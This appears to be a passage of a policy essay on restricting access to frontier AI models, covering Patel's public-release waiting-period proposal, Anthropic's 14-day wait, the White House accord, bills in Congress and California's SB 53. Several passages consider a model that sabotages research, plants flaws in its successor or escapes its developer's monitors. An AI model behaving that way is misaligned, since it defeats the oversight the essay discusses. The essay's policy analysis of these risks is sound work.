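A growing share of AI use takes place inside the companies that develop it. The Situational Awareness letter estimates that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. A cap or classifier that applies only to customers would not cover this internal use, which may be riskier than customer use if the danger is a model that sabotages research or hides flaws in its successor.

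### Patel's proposal

Amodei wanted a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. On 2 December 2026, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed starting the wait only when the public could use the model, and making it at least 90 days.

Mythos shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose each rule had applied in 2026, that a wait based on internal use began on 24 February, and that Fable 5's launch on 9 June counted as the public release:

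| Waiting period | First day Mythos could have helped build a successor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Patel's 90 days after public release | 7 September |

If the 19 days when Fable 5 was suspended did not count, Patel's date would move to 26 September.

Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen unless someone acts. To release a model, a developer has to build classifiers and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud companies, and train the model for tasks that its own researchers don't need. Each release may also alarm workers and governments. A developer may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model. A developer following these incentives would keep its best models to itself and could describe the decision as caution.

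Patel's main argument is that a model too dangerous for customers is also too dangerous to train its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch it planting flaws in the next model. Patel says the problems a developer must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build a successor.

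Patel's argument applies fully to a model that misbehaves on its own, but less to misuse. A company that fears only criminals can consistently let its staff use a model that it won't sell, but not if it also doubts the model's honesty.

It is also unclear how much a trouble-free public release would show. AdamYedidia supports the proposal but is less convinced that 90 days of public use without trouble would be strong evidence that a model can safely build its successor. Patel would allow the public version to refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. In that case, public use wouldn't test the model on the work that worries Patel most.

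The rule could also give a developer in a hurry a reason to release early, because each week spent on safeguards before release would delay the start of the waiting period. The rule would therefore need to be combined with minimum standards for release. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Under Amodei's rule, the waiting period for an unreleased model could expire during such a pause, while under Patel's it would not begin.

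### Five things to check before relying on a restriction

Anyone planning around a voluntary restriction can ask the following:

- **Has the developer published what would end it?** A test score or a date is useful. "When we have adequate safeguards" leaves the decision with the developer.
- **Can an outsider verify that the restriction is in force?** The outsider needs enough access to find a breach, and the freedom to publish it.
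- **Does it cover the developer's own use?** This matters most if the danger comes from the model itself, and less if the developer fears criminals.
- **What would a breach cost?** A company that lies to customers or investors about its precautions may face a lawsuit. One that openly withdraws a promise usually breaks no law.
- **How much notice would the developer give?** A hospital that needs three months to repair its systems needs three months' notice, or should begin the repairs now.

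Anthropic's 14-day wait does well on the third question because it restricts the company's own use. There may also be some outside verification, since METR agreed in October to assess the company's models and safety practices. But Anthropic adopted the wait as a voluntary experiment and can presumably end it by its own choice. A customer or official could reasonably treat the wait as a sign of what Anthropic is willing to try, but should not assume it will still be in place in a year.

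The advance commitments that Kembery and Reed proposed cover the first question best. Developers would publish a grid that pairs each kind of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights, with each group of users, and test the risks of every combination. The example grid lists governments, auditors, researchers and the public as users, but not the developer's own staff. Kembery and Reed also warn that policies companies adopt but don't carry out could reduce support for laws without making access safer.

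### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is broader but looser. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it is one page long and asks companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

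The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas they could not check some of the promises made in 2023.

Congress is considering three major proposals, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government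 evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

| Condition | Kembery and Reed | White House accord | Bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for access | Yes, for each group of users | No, it concerns controls and audits | A regulator would judge whether a model is too dangerous |
| Outside verification | Records that outsiders can examine | Outside auditors | Government evaluations, with evaluators inside companies under the SAFE AI Act |
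| The developer's own use | Staff are not among the groups in the example | Internal controls | Clearest in the SAFE AI Act, while the MONITOR Act's approval applies to release |
| Cost of a breach | Embarrassment | Embarrassment | The government could block a model, and the SAFE AI Act adds liability |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some voluntary promises binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons, so the public may learn of a change only after it has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in March 2026 was running at $19 billion a year, or more than $1 million every half hour. The law also leaves developers largely free to decide how much to promise.

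A regulator solves some of these problems but creates others. Toh and Jain note that developers can set access levels quickly but without independent verification, while legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and coarse. They would have an independent body set the levels. The government's interventions in June 2026 showed what can go wrong without clear rules. Investors and executives told Axios they wanted regulation instead of case-by-case decisions about access. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that companies might game any benchmarks the rules relied on.

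Lifland accepts that officials would make disputed judgements about which models to block, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. That seems right for risks to people who never agreed to them, provided that the regulator has to explain its decisions. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would not begin until about June 2028. Until then, officials and customers would be relying mainly on what developers choose to do.
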